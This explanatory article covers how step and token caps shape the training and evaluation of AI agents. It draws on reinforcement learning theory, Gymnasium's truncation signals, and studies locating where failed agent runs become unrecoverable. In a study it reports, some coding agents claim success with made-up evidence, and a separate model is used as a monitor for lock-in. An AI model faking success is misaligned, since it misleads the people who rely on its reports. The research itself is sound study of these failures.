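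The assumption that attempts are independent can matter even more. Suppose the agent diagnoses the fault correctly 30% of the time, and the repair works if and only if the diagnosis is right. The first attempt still has a 30% chance of success. But if the agent keeps the same diagnosis, seven attempts together also have a 30% chance, not the 92% in the table. To benefit from the other 24 steps, the agent has to treat the first failure as evidence that its diagnosis is wrong. The airline agent didn't do this when it tried one payment method after another.

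## What does reinforcement learning say about time limits?

An agent can still learn by trial and error without a complete model of the task. In reinforcement learning, it acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Developers train many language-model agents this way. The training runs also have caps, so developers have to decide what the agent should learn from a run that reaches its cap.

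### The best action depends on the time left

An agent's return is the total reward it collects from some moment until the run ends. The value of a state is the expected return from that state. In a finite-horizon problem, which ends after a fixed number of steps, each state has a separate value for each number of steps left. When the only reward is one point for success, this value is the goal probability from planning theory.

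Backward induction calculates these values when the probabilities are known. Like limited-budget planning, it works upwards from the states with no steps left, which are worth zero because there is nothing more to earn. With n steps left:

> V(s, n) = the maximum, over actions, of the expected value of [reward + V(next state, n − 1)]

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a car stuck behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. Waiting in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, but a 10% chance of causing a crash, which ends the run. We assume the car otherwise stays where it is. Only reaching the exit earns a reward.

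One slot from the exit with one step left, the driver should overtake, because 80% is better than 50%. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if that fails gives 50% + 50% × 80% = 90%. Overtaking straight away gives 80% + 10% × 80% = 88%, so the driver should wait. Continuing in this way gives the best action and the chance of reaching the exit in each situation:

| Steps left | One slot away | Two slots away | Three slots away |
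|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overtake, 80% | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| 2 | Wait, 90% | Overtake, 64% | Out of reach |
| 3 | Wait, 95% | Overtake, 78% | Overtake, 51% |
| 4 | Wait, 98% | Wait, 87% | Overtake, 68% |
| 5 | Wait, 99% | Wait, 92% | Wait, 77% |

The effect is much larger over the whole distance. With exactly nine steps to cover nine slots, a driver who always overtakes reaches the exit 13% of the time, and one who always waits reaches it 0.2% of the time. With unlimited time, the driver who always waits is certain to reach the exit, while the one who always overtakes crashes first in 65% of runs.

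A crash takes away only the driver's remaining chance of success, which is small when waiting would probably fail anyway. For the same reason, a coding agent with one step left should submit an untested fix, unless a bad fix would do more harm than running out of time.

### What an agent learns without a clock

If an agent's input doesn't include the remaining time, the same situation looks identical with one step left and with five, so the agent can't adjust its choice. Pardo and colleagues showed this with a driving task in which an agent can wait or overtake. When its input included the remaining time, the agent learned to adapt its driving to the deadline. Without it, the agent settled on a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position on the road, and the mixture depended on the random numbers used in training.

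In the Last Moment problem, the agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B and earn one point. B has no exit, and the agent loses one point for each step it spends there. If it jumps with k steps left, its return is 1 − (k − 1), or 2 − k. In a ten-step run, it gets 1 for jumping at the last step and −8 for jumping at the first. An agent that observes the remaining time can learn to stay for nine steps and then jump, but the best policy for an agent that doesn't is never to jump.

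No action leads out of state B, but the deadline makes being there harmless at the last step. By contrast, the invoice agent's mistake was easy to repair until the deadline made it final.

An agent that plans only up to a deadline can behave badly when what happens afterward matters. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in 300 steps. The version that could track the time left learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and would have fallen had the simulation continued. Similarly, a coding agent scored only on its final tests loses no points by leaving temporary files all over a project at step 50.

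The third problem, a grid with two goals, shows how an agent's value estimates become distorted when it can't see how much time is left. Reaching one goal earns 50 points and reaching the other earns 20. Each move loses one point, staying put loses none, and the run ends after three steps. The best policy is to head for the closest goal if it is within reach, and otherwise to stay put.

Many learning algorithms estimate a state's value partly from their own estimate for the next state, which researchers call bootstrapping. After each move, the algorithm adjusts the value towards a target:

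> target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next state

Here γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for slightly less, and Pardo and colleagues set it to 0.99. When a run ends, nothing follows, so the target is the reward alone. An agent without a clock gets both kinds of target for the same cell. On about a third of its moves the run ends immediately afterwards, and on the others it doesn't. The learned value is therefore an average. For cells that aren't next to a goal, it comes to:

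> V(cell) = −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × V(best neighboring cell)

The next table compares the true values near the larger goal, leaving the smaller one aside, with the values this formula gives.

| Moves to the goal | True value, 3 steps left | True value, 2 steps left | True value, 1 step left | Learned without a clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 19.7 |
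| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The agent can never reach a goal four moves away, yet it assigns a value of 12 to the cell at that distance. The cell three moves away gets much of its value from visits with three steps left. That value carries over to the cell four moves away, even though an agent starting there would reach the next cell with only two steps left. Pardo and colleagues describe this as value leaking to states that are out of reach. The trained agent heads for the nearest goal even when it can't get there, and loses a point for each move.

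Algorithms that learn only from the complete return of each run don't have this leak, because they use the actual return instead of an estimate. They still can't solve the Last Moment problem without a clock. Language-model agents usually learn from complete returns, so the second difficulty matters more for them. An agent that sees its whole history can count its own steps, which is enough if the cap never changes. If the cap varies between runs, or compaction removes the early steps, the agent can't work out how many steps it has left.

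Pardo and colleagues also tested the clock on 19 simulated robot-control tasks with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The clock improved performance on many of them. Agents without it often kept up at first and then stopped improving. As they got better at staying upright, they reached the time limit more often, and similar-looking states began to produce very different returns. But agents without a clock can still do well if they rarely reach the limit, or if they can infer the time from something they observe, such as the distance covered.

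### When the limit exists only in training

Sometimes the task has no time limit, but developers stop training runs early so that the agent starts again from varied situations. If the algorithm treats these stops as real endings, it ignores any reward the agent could have earned afterwards. Pardo and colleagues recommend partial-episode bootstrapping, which adds the estimated value of the last state, as if the run had continued.

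With this change, the agent on the two-goal grid learned to head for the 50-point goal from everywhere, which is right when time is unlimited. The one-legged robot trained in runs of 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The method depends on good estimates of the last state's value, so the agent needs enough experience of what comes after the cutoff.

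Gym, a standard library of training environments, used to return a single signal, "done", whenever a run ended, which made it easy to mistake a time limit for a real ending. Its successor, Gymnasium, returns two signals. "Terminated" means the run reached an ending that is part of the task, such as success or a fall. "Truncated" means something outside the task stopped the run, which *Gymnasium* (2024) describes as "a rather arbitrary cutoff". The algorithm should add the estimated value of the last state after truncation but not after termination.

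Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains the decision to report termination and truncation separately. In July 2022, the foundation checked the top four Google results for tutorials on DQN, another popular learning algorithm, and only one made the distinction correctly. It rejected designs that would have let old code keep running, because users would never have noticed the error. Newer libraries have also separated the two signals. *Jaxnasium* (2026) also keeps the last observation of each finished run, so that the algorithm can still estimate that observation's value after the environment resets.

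A time limit can belong to either category. If the limit is part of the task, the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* counts it as termination and requires the agent's observations to include the remaining time. A 50-step cap is part of the task if customers will run the agent under the same cap, but not if the developer chose it only to save computation during training. Benchmarks usually make time limits part of the task. On one coding benchmark that Epoch AI tracks, for example, timeouts and overfull context windows count as failures, while faults in the provider's servers don't count.

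### What capped runs teach language models

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a common training method, group-relative policy optimization. The agent attempts the same task several times. The algorithm scores each finished run and subtracts the group's average score, usually also dividing by the spread of the scores. The model then becomes more likely to repeat everything it wrote in above-average runs and less likely to repeat what it wrote in below-average ones.

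This method never estimates the value of a state, so it cannot follow Pardo and colleagues' suggestion of adding such an estimate to a truncated run's score. Developers have tried other rules. Suppose that in a group of four runs on the invoice bug, two submitted a fix and two reached the cap. One of the capped runs had a working fix in place but kept testing it, and the other was in a loop. The table shows each run's score minus the group average under three rules.

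| Run | Capped runs score zero | Model doesn't learn from capped runs | Harness grades capped runs at half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a working fix | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.625 |
| Submitted a broken fix | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.375 |
| Capped with a working fix | −0.25 | No effect | +0.125 |
| Capped in a loop | −0.25 | No effect | −0.375 |

The first rule treats an almost finished repair and a loop as equally bad. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdaTurn* that this discourages long attempts and makes the agent dependent on the cap it trained with.

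The second rule, masking, excludes capped runs from the model update. In the version that *Video-o3* (2026) and *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) use, capped runs still count towards the group average, as in the table. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), on training a coding agent, masks runs that reach the limit on context, steps or time. An agent may find a correct fix by accident and then keep editing unrelated files, and rewarding such a run would also reinforce the pointless edits. In a test on a smaller model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in the training reward.

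Masking overlong runs can also make loops more common as training continues. Golubev and colleagues found that overlong runs in their setting were often repetitive, and a model that never learns from those runs gets no penalty for looping.

*SWE-Master* (2026) reports that masking made its coding agent's training reward decline until training collapsed. It attributes the difference from Together AI's result to its model having already learned from many long examples and training on harder problems. Scoring capped runs as zero also made training collapse.

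Early in that training, about 20% of runs reached a cap, and in 24.3% of these the project already contained a working fix. So roughly one run in twenty failed only because the agent never submitted. These agents kept checking a fix that already worked or wrote tests too strict for any reasonable fix to pass. *SWE-Master* therefore uses the third rule. The harness submits whatever is in the project at the cap, and a working fix earns half the normal reward.

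With this rule, the training reward rose steadily. The trained agent solved 61.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, compared with 57.8% before reinforcement learning. This gain came from the whole training procedure, so we can't attribute it to the half-reward rule alone. The agent also didn't learn to finish early, and its runs clustered at 120 to 140 turns out of a maximum of 150. Half credit gives the agent a reason to keep working late in a run, which helps with slow repairs but leaves few turns to recover from another mistake.

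*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) uses more selective masking for models that write code in a single response. It masks an overlong response only if the response meets further conditions, including not being repetitive, so the model still learns from responses that loop. When the developers masked every overlong response, performance rose quickly and then fell. With selective masking, performance was steadier and ended higher.

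### Penalties, forced answers and restarts

A length penalty gives the agent a reason to finish before the cap. Golubev and colleagues subtract nothing until a run reaches a threshold, and then an amount that grows with each step and equals one full point at the cap:

> penalty = (steps taken − threshold) / (cap − threshold)

With a threshold of 40 steps and a cap of 80, a success at step 60 earns 0.5, and a success at step 80 earns zero, the same as a failure before step 40. Each step past the threshold subtracts 1/40 of a point, so a ten-step repair that starts at step 60 loses a quarter of a point. It is worth attempting only if it raises the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. A repair that ends before step 40 carries no penalty, so the rule rewards agents for finding their mistakes early. It may also teach them to abandon late repairs that a customer would gladly have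 waited for.

Liang and colleagues train the final decision directly. Their agents answer questions about detailed images by zooming in on one region after another. If an agent asks for another look after using all its turns, the harness replaces the request with a message telling the agent that its budget is exhausted and it must give its best answer. The algorithm then scores this answer. The cap varies between 4 and 12 turns during training, and the agent is told its cap.

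Mini-o3, an older agent, was trained with masking. On the hardest set of questions, its score fell from 48.0% with 32 turns to 26.5% with four, often because it was still calling the zoom tool when the run ended. The new agent scored 39.0% with four turns and 48.1% with 32. Some of the gain at four turns may come from the harness, which also forces an answer at test time. But training on the forced answer alone worked less well than training on the whole run, so the agent evidently also learned to search differently before the last turn.

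*LexiHorizon* (2026) restarts a search agent from the original question when it has written too much since its last start, up to a fixed number of times. Continuing an unproductive run would use more budget and might fix the agent more firmly on a wrong idea. Restarting works well for search because reading documents changes only the agent's history. A coding agent, however, would still find its earlier edits in the files after a restart unless the harness also restored the files.

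### Raising the cap during training

An agent that trains only on short runs gets little practice at long repairs, but an agent early in training may use the extra steps of a long run unproductively. Some developers therefore raise the limit once the agent has learned the basics. Golubev and colleagues trained an agent first with a context of about 65,000 tokens, then doubled both the context and the maximum number of turns. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0%, but the second stage also used harder problems and different training settings. On two newer sets of problems, the score barely changed.

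A higher cap can also make training unstable. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) trains agents to query databases whose structure they have to discover. Raising the training cap from 8 to 10 turns improved accuracy, but at 12 the agents took many more turns and accuracy dropped sharply. *TRUST-SQL* suggests that such a loose cap fails to discourage redundant exploration. The best combination was a cap of 10 turns in training and 15 in use, so agents may benefit from training under a tighter limit than they will face in use.

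*BranPO* (2026) reports the same problem after extending the training of search agents to eight interactions. A rule that masks redundant steps kept the number of searches under control, and without it the agents searched more and more. An agent given more steps therefore also seems to need a signal that discourages waste, because otherwise it uses the extra steps to repeat work instead of fixing mistakes.

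### Discounting sets no deadline

Discounting is another way to make an agent prefer early success. With a discount of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, and one ten steps later for 35%. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so people often say that such an agent looks about ten steps ahead, though there is no cutoff at step ten. The discount is equivalent to a 10% chance that the run ends after each step, however many steps the agent has already taken.

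In the queue of cars, no discount makes the driver wait at first and overtake when time is short, because the future looks the same at every step. The best policy is to wait in every slot with a discount of 0.9, and to overtake in every slot with a discount below about 0.86. With one step left and one slot to go, waiting gives the driver a 50% chance of arriving, compared with 80% for overtaking.

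Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, use a discount of 0.9 to measure how well language-model agents recover when their tools fail. They define recovery regret as the extra discounted loss an agent suffers compared with the best recovery policy. Their law predicts it from an efficiency score, which is the success rate reduced somewhat for the tokens used:

> regret ≈ (1 − efficiency) / (1 − 0.9) = 10 × (1 − efficiency)

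An agent with no recovery method had an efficiency of 0.312, which predicts a regret of 6.88, and the observed regret was 7.17. For the paper's own recovery method, the predicted regret was 1.86 and the observed regret was 1.87. The fit is hard to interpret because the paper measures regret against the best policy tested. That policy's regret should be zero, but the lowest regret listed is 1.87.

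Their runs stop when a cost budget runs out, but the law doesn't include the remaining budget. The derivation starts with a fixed number of steps, then replaces the sum of their weights with the total for an endless run, which is 10. This makes almost no difference for a run of 50 steps, whose weights add up to 9.95, but the weights for a run of six steps add up to only 4.7.

The law therefore describes how efficiently an agent recovers on average, but not whether a particular run can still recover. Two agents with the same efficiency get the same predicted regret, even if one has thirty steps left when its tool fails and the other has nine. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu also note that the prediction becomes less accurate when retries are almost free, for example when an agent can repeat a call up to fifteen times. The number of retries left can then decide the outcome, as it did for the repair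 that works 30% of the time.

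## How do researchers find the point after which a run cannot be saved?

Researchers have to examine a particular run to find out whether it was still recoverable at step 20, because a law about average recovery can't be used to determine this for a single run. Some read the run's record and judge when it could last have been saved. Others restore an earlier state, let an agent continue from there, and see whether it finishes. Both methods are indirect, because an exact answer requires knowing the shortest way to finish from each state, which nobody knows for most open-ended tasks.

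### What a rerun can prove

Suppose a failed run had a budget of T steps. Researchers restore its state after step k and have an agent try to finish the task from there. If the agent succeeds in no more than T − k steps, the run was still recoverable after step k. When outcomes are certain, the run was also recoverable at every earlier point, because the recoverability flag that Ishmam and Marino define never changes from unrecoverable to recoverable during a run. A single success within the remaining budget therefore shows that the first fatal step came after step k, even if every rerun from an earlier step has failed.

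A failed rerun shows only that this attempt didn't find a repair. Further failures slowly lower the plausible chance that the agent would succeed. The table gives the highest success rate that would still leave a 5% chance that all the reruns fail.

| Reruns, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 300 | 1% |

These figures apply only to the agent that made the attempts. For example, the 32 failed attempts to continue Shen and colleagues' Matplotlib run don't rule out a rescue by someone else.

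To show that nobody could have saved a run, researchers need an estimate that never overstates the remaining work, like those planners use. Successful reruns give a lower bound on the first fatal step, and these estimates give an upper bound. If a rerun succeeds from the state after step 14, and the estimate rules out success from the state after step 24, the first fatal step is between steps 15 and 24, inclusive.

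### Marking the deadline by hand

Ishmam and Marino had two annotators mark the first fatal step in each run from a sample of 200 failed runs by three small web agents. The annotators did not see each other's marks or the teacher model's.

Finding this point requires estimating how many more steps the agent needs to finish the task. One task is to order three groceries from an online shop and report the confirmation codes. Suppose the agent has bought the first product and then wanders from page to page. Each of the two remaining orders takes five steps (open the shop, type the product's name, press Enter, open the result, click "Buy Now") and sending the codes takes one more, so the agent needs 11 steps. With a budget of 30, step 20 is the first fatal step because it leaves only 10. An annotator who spots a shortcut that saves one step per order would mark step 22 instead. The mark comes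 too early if the annotator overlooks a shortcut and too late if they overlook an obstacle.

The teacher had also picked a step in each run. Ishmam and Marino compared its choices with the annotators' marks under two definitions of the point after which a run cannot be saved. The strict definition uses the budget, as in the grocery example. The other uses the step where the agent enters a loop it never escapes.

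| Reading of the point of failure | Teacher too early | Exact | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining budget no longer suffices | 93% | 7% | Never |
| Agent enters a loop it never leaves | About two-thirds | About a quarter | About 10% |

Whether a teacher's chosen step is early or late depends on which point it is compared with. In the earlier example of a 30-step run, the agent started looping at step 6 and still had time to finish until step 23. If the teacher picked step 8, its choice would be two steps after the loop started and 15 steps before the deadline.

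Most of the teacher's answers come before the deadline, as expected, because its task was closer to finding a root cause. If the annotators' marks are right, the result supports the way Ishmam and Marino use the teacher, which works with early choices but not late ones. The teacher made no late choices in 200 runs, so the true rate of late choices is probably below 1.5%. But it found the deadline itself in only 14 of those runs, so the result isn't evidence that a model can identify the point of no return.

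In a small takeover test, the teacher took control of 15 failed runs at the step it had picked in each, and it solved 14 of the tasks. Each success is stronger evidence than an annotator's opinion because it shows a working repair. However, the picked steps came very early, after an average of about two others in runs that averaged 29 steps. Almost the whole budget was left, so the successes show little more than that the tasks were solvable at the start.

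In the one failed takeover, the teacher had picked the first step. Ishmam and Marino attributed the failure to the teacher's inability to do the task rather than its choice of step, because they assume that every task is solvable from its initial state. Without that assumption, either could have been the cause.

### Marking where recovery stopped

Most annotators base their labels on what the agent did rather than on what it could have done. Zhao and colleagues labelled 1,184 failed runs by coding agents working through a text terminal, across 89 tasks and 21 combinations of model and harness. They marked up to three points in each run: the decisive error, the lock-in step (after which they saw no recovery) and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had reached these points by about steps 7, 12 and 16 respectively, and the median run lasted 27 steps.

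The median steps for the decisive error and lock-in are five steps apart, but the median gap between them within a run is only one step. The two came at the same step in 39% of the runs and more than ten steps apart in another 20%. These long gaps help explain why the medians are further apart. Failing agents therefore often lose the chance to recover almost as soon as they make the decisive error, but a sizeable minority have a long period in which they might still recover.

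It is harder to say what happens at lock-in. All these runs failed, so none of the agents fully recovered after the decisive error. The lack of recovery therefore can't by itself distinguish the decisive error from lock-in, and annotators have to judge when an agent stopped correcting its mistake and began to build on it. This change in the agent's behavior may happen long before the budget runs short.

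The agents' behavior after lock-in suggests that many of them still had steps to spare. Zhao and colleagues sorted the runs by what the agent mostly did next:

| Main behavior after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
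| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The last four groups, with 82% of the runs, typically went on for eight steps or more, while a typical successful recovery took five. These runs may have needed longer repairs, but many agents evidently had enough steps left to attempt some repair. Zhao and colleagues regard the steps after lock-in as waste and recommend capping the length of repairs. However, a cap at the typical length could cut off many successful recoveries, since about half of them took at least that long.

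Fabricated success appeared at some point in 26% of the failed runs, including runs in which another behavior took up more steps. In 84% of these cases it began at or after lock-in, and the median start was the lock-in step itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure and not its cause. The labelling may partly explain this close timing, if annotators took a faked result as the sign that an agent had stopped trying to correct its mistake. Under Ishmam and Marino's definition, fabrication can also make a run unrecoverable, because an agent that submits a false result with steps left gives up any repairs it could have made in those steps.

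Zhao and colleagues left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, because incomplete records are hard to annotate. Their dataset therefore lacks runs cut off by a time limit, which are the clearest cases of a budget making a mistake impossible to fix.

### Recognizing lock-in during the run

An annotator who has read a failed run to its end knows the outcome. To find out how much can be detected earlier, Zhao and colleagues gave a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the opening part of a run and asked whether lock-in had already passed. They tested this monitor on 2,659 openings from 600 runs, half of them successful.

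When the monitor reported lock-in, it was right 82% of the time. But it missed most cases. With only the name of the task, it caught 18.2% of them, and with a list of the task's main requirements it caught 28.8%. The list helped most when the agent's behavior looked reasonable in itself:

| Cause of the decisive error | Caught with the task's name | Caught with its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
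| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Gap in capability | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |

A monitor can often detect that an agent is struggling with a missing program without being given the details of the task, but it needs the task's requirements to detect that a competent-looking agent has skipped one. The monitor raised false alarms on only 2–3% of the early parts of successful runs, so the improvement didn't come from flagging hard tasks in general.

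The warnings also came late. The median alarm coincided with lock-in, and the monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures beforehand. Late warnings may still be useful if lock-in means that the agent has stopped correcting itself and budget remains, because a person or a stronger model might be able to make the repair. The study doesn't test this, and it leaves open whether agents can forecast their own failures.

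### Resuming from every step

Researchers can test for this point with reruns instead of relying on an annotator's judgment. In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) studied agents that plan trips by looking up trains, hotels and restaurants and then writing an itinerary. From failed runs, they kept the record up to a given step, including all the tool results, and had a fixed model continue the task without telling it what had gone wrong. They repeated this for each step and treated the last one from which the model succeeded as the point after which the run could not be saved.

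The probe located lock-in, the point after which a run cannot be saved, in 20 cases. It fell in the middle of the run in 14 of them, at the first step in four, and at the last step in two. A separate, rule-based check for where the error became visible found a conflict between the plan and the tool results in 27 of 112 failed runs. In all 27, the wrong value first appeared when the agent wrote the final itinerary, even though it had looked up the correct value earlier.

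It is odd that such errors become unrecoverable several steps before anyone writes them down. Looking up a train doesn't destroy anything, so a model that resumes late in the run could in principle check every requirement and write a correct plan. According to the paper, the kept part of the record has already committed the plan to the error. But that commitment is in the history the model reads, and a model that questioned the history could drop it. The probe therefore measures when this model stops finding the repair, which is the third reading set out earlier.

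Agents that know what is wrong can repair errors from much further back. In another part of *PIVOT*, the benchmark's grader told the agent which requirements its plan had violated, but not how to meet them. In one case, the agent had invented an early train after its search returned only an afternoon one, and the rest of the day's schedule depended on that train. The correction took eight new tool calls, and those in four other worked examples took between three and 23. The examples don't give the limit for the original runs, so it is unclear whether repairs of that length would have fitted within it.

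The probe's result also depends on chance. When Claude 4.5 Opus continued only once from each step, the estimated fatal step was within one step of the majority label in 63% of cases and at least two steps away in the other 37%. A majority rule is sensible for estimating where a model usually succeeds, but it is wrong for finding the first fatal step, because a run is still recoverable at a late step if even one attempt in ten succeeds from there within the original budget.

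### Handing the run to other models

A different agent may find what the first one missed. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 270 failed runs, 163 by simulated robots and 107 by agents that operate a computer's screen. Annotators located the earliest mistake that contributed to each failure, called the source error. The harness then replayed the actions before that mistake, and one of five models took over.

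Each model tried every run twice. In one attempt it received only a description and classification of the source error. In the other it also received the evidence for the diagnosis and an account of how the error had spread. The models finished the task in 30.9% of attempts with the shorter diagnosis and 31.9% with the longer one, a difference small enough to be chance. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recovered about 38% of the runs with either diagnosis.

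The model failed both times in the other 841 of the 1,350 pairs of attempts (62%). Many of the tasks were probably too hard for the models or too long for the rerun's limits, so a failed rerun does not prove that a run was lost. If it did, most of these runs would have been lost before the mistake that the annotators blamed. The rates also cover all planned reruns, so any rerun whose replay broke down would count as unrecovered.

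Some reruns fail for reasons that have little to do with recoverability. In one case, a robot had to move a plum, and the diagnosed mistake was picking up a plate. GPT-5.6 Luna moved the plate anyway and ended the run. In another, the original robot had kept trying to pick up a can in the wrong place. Qwen3.5-27B corrected that error by going to the right table and getting the can, but it then failed the task by putting the can in a drawer instead of on a counter.

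Single attempts are unreliable here too. In 170 pairs, a third of those with at least one success, the model succeeded with one diagnosis and failed with the other. The failed attempt alone would have understated what the model could do. It therefore makes sense to count a run as recoverable if any of the ten attempts across the five models succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's successes alone show that at least 38% of runs were recoverable within the rerun's budget.

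### Which budget does the rerun get?

Most of this evidence does not meet the last condition of the definition. In *Fine-MFA*, every rerun gets a fresh two hours. A model on a computer task is also limited to 100 actions and 120 decisions, and a model controlling a robot to 50 actions and 60 decisions. These limits do not depend on how much the original agent had used.

A fresh allowance of actions can be too large or too small. The original robot runs had a median length of 11 steps, so 50 actions may be far more than the failed agent had left, and a success may depend on the extra steps. The computer runs had a median length of 167 steps, so 100 actions may be too few to finish some tasks even without another mistake. A failure in those runs may therefore reflect a limit that the original agent never faced.

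Rerunning a task from the beginning departs further from the definition. Qi and colleagues had a model diagnose failed runs, then had the agent GLM-5.1 restart those tasks with the diagnosis in its instructions. On airline customer-service tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 78% to 90%. This confirms that the additional tasks were solvable, but not that the agent could have saved its first attempt partway through. Some of the gain may also come from trying again.

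| Evidence | Who continues the run | Budget | Does it test the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishmam and Marino, 200 marked runs | Nobody | Remaining steps | Yes, if the annotators judge the shortest repair correctly |
| Ishmam and Marino, 15 takeovers | A stronger model | Remaining steps, in the accompanying proof | Successes do, but only near the start |
| Shen and colleagues | The same agent | Remaining steps | Successes do |
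| Zhao and colleagues, lock-in marks | Nobody | Not part of the mark | No |
| *PIVOT*, 20 probed cases | A fixed model | Not stated | Unclear |
| *Fine-MFA*, 270 runs | Five models | Fresh | No |
| Qi and colleagues, new attempts | GLM-5.1 | A new run from the start | No |

A study that gives reruns a fresh budget could still test the definition if it recorded how many steps each success took. Suppose the original agent had 25 steps left, and reruns from that point succeed after 18, 31 and 44 steps. Only the first would have fit in the remaining budget, but one success is enough to show that the run was recoverable. This check can't be made from an overall success rate alone. Fresh budgets can also help explain failures. If a run fails with the remaining steps but succeeds with more, a shortage of steps is a plausible cause.

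### Agreement and hindsight

When researchers can't rerun the agent, the evidence depends on whether annotators agree and on what they know. Qi and colleagues had three people mark the critical error, the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, in 486 failed runs. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.91 for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for coding runs, which averaged 120. At least two of the three people chose the same step in 98% of the customer-service runs and 92% of the coding runs. People can often agree on where a run went wrong, but agreeing is harder in long runs because there are more mistakes to choose from.

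In Zhao and colleagues' study, the two annotators of each failed terminal run agreed even more closely, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94 for all three marks. This figure is less impressive because weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Both annotators also reviewed the same draft, written by Claude Opus 4.6, so they may have agreed partly because they accepted the same suggestions.

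Ishmam and Marino, whose annotation comes closest to the definition, report no measure of agreement between annotators for their 200 runs. Two people who agree on the mistake may still disagree on the deadline, because each has to work out the shortest repair. In the grocery example, overlooking one shortcut moved the deadline by two steps.

Models are much less reliable than people at this. Qi and colleagues' own method, the best they tested, picked the exact critical step in 34% of runs on average across seven sets of tasks, and in 24% of the long coding runs. A harness that used such a method to choose a restart point would usually pick a different step from the annotators, though a slightly earlier step might work just as well.

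All these annotators and models have information showing that the run failed, and most also have details of how it failed. This helps when applying Ishmam and Marino's definition, since an annotator should use all the evidence that emerged later. It is a problem when assessing what the agent could have worked out at the time. The diagnoses in *Fine-MFA* can include evidence that appeared only after the takeover point. If a model succeeds with such help, a repair existed, but the original agent may have had no way to distinguish that repair from the alternatives.

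## How many failed runs would a larger budget have saved?

Raising a cap is another way to find out whether it caused a failure. The invoice agent found its mistake at step 41 and needed twelve more steps, so a cap of 53 would have been enough. Experiments with higher caps can cover thousands of runs, but most of these experiments record only whether the agent succeeded, not which mistakes it repaired.

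### Raising the cap to millions of tokens

McFadyen and colleagues tested 12 models on seven benchmarks, with caps of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. They ran six of the models on the five main benchmarks, for a total of about 24,000 runs. The results for the other two benchmarks, which test hacking, came from earlier tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and cover ten models on one and five on the other.

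The researchers gave every run the full budget and recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first submitted a correct answer, instead of repeating the runs at each cap. A run that first succeeded at 3 million tokens counts as a failure under any smaller cap and a success under any larger one. The difference between the scores at two caps is therefore the share of runs that succeeded within the larger cap but not within the smaller one.

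| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens) | Raised cap (tokens) | Success at raised cap | Gain in points | Share of failures saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 62.5% | 11.7 | 24% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 41.7% | 11.9 | 17% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 65.7% | 1.3 | 4% |
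| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 67.3% | 0.3 | 1% |

The last column is the gain divided by the share of runs that failed under the usual cap. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, about 70% of runs failed at 64,000 tokens, and the larger budget saved about one in six of them. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, raising the cap from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points.

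The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual caps are already high. Published evaluations limit them by time or number of turns. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into token ranges, and the table uses the top of each range as the starting budget. For SWE-Bench Pro, the bottom of the range is about 473,000 tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the cap rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The number of runs saved by a larger budget therefore depends heavily on the size of the original budget.

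Some hacking tasks need far more tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's shorter exercises only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. This simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI also found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, even when it counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. Under a fixed cap, long tasks therefore tend to start with the fewest tokens to spare, so an agent may be unable to recover from a mistake that it could easily have recovered from on a short task.

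### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether success was still rising at the largest budget. They call a curve flat if its slope there is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. This is a low bar, because a curve counts as still rising if the last doubling of the budget added just over 0.3 points.

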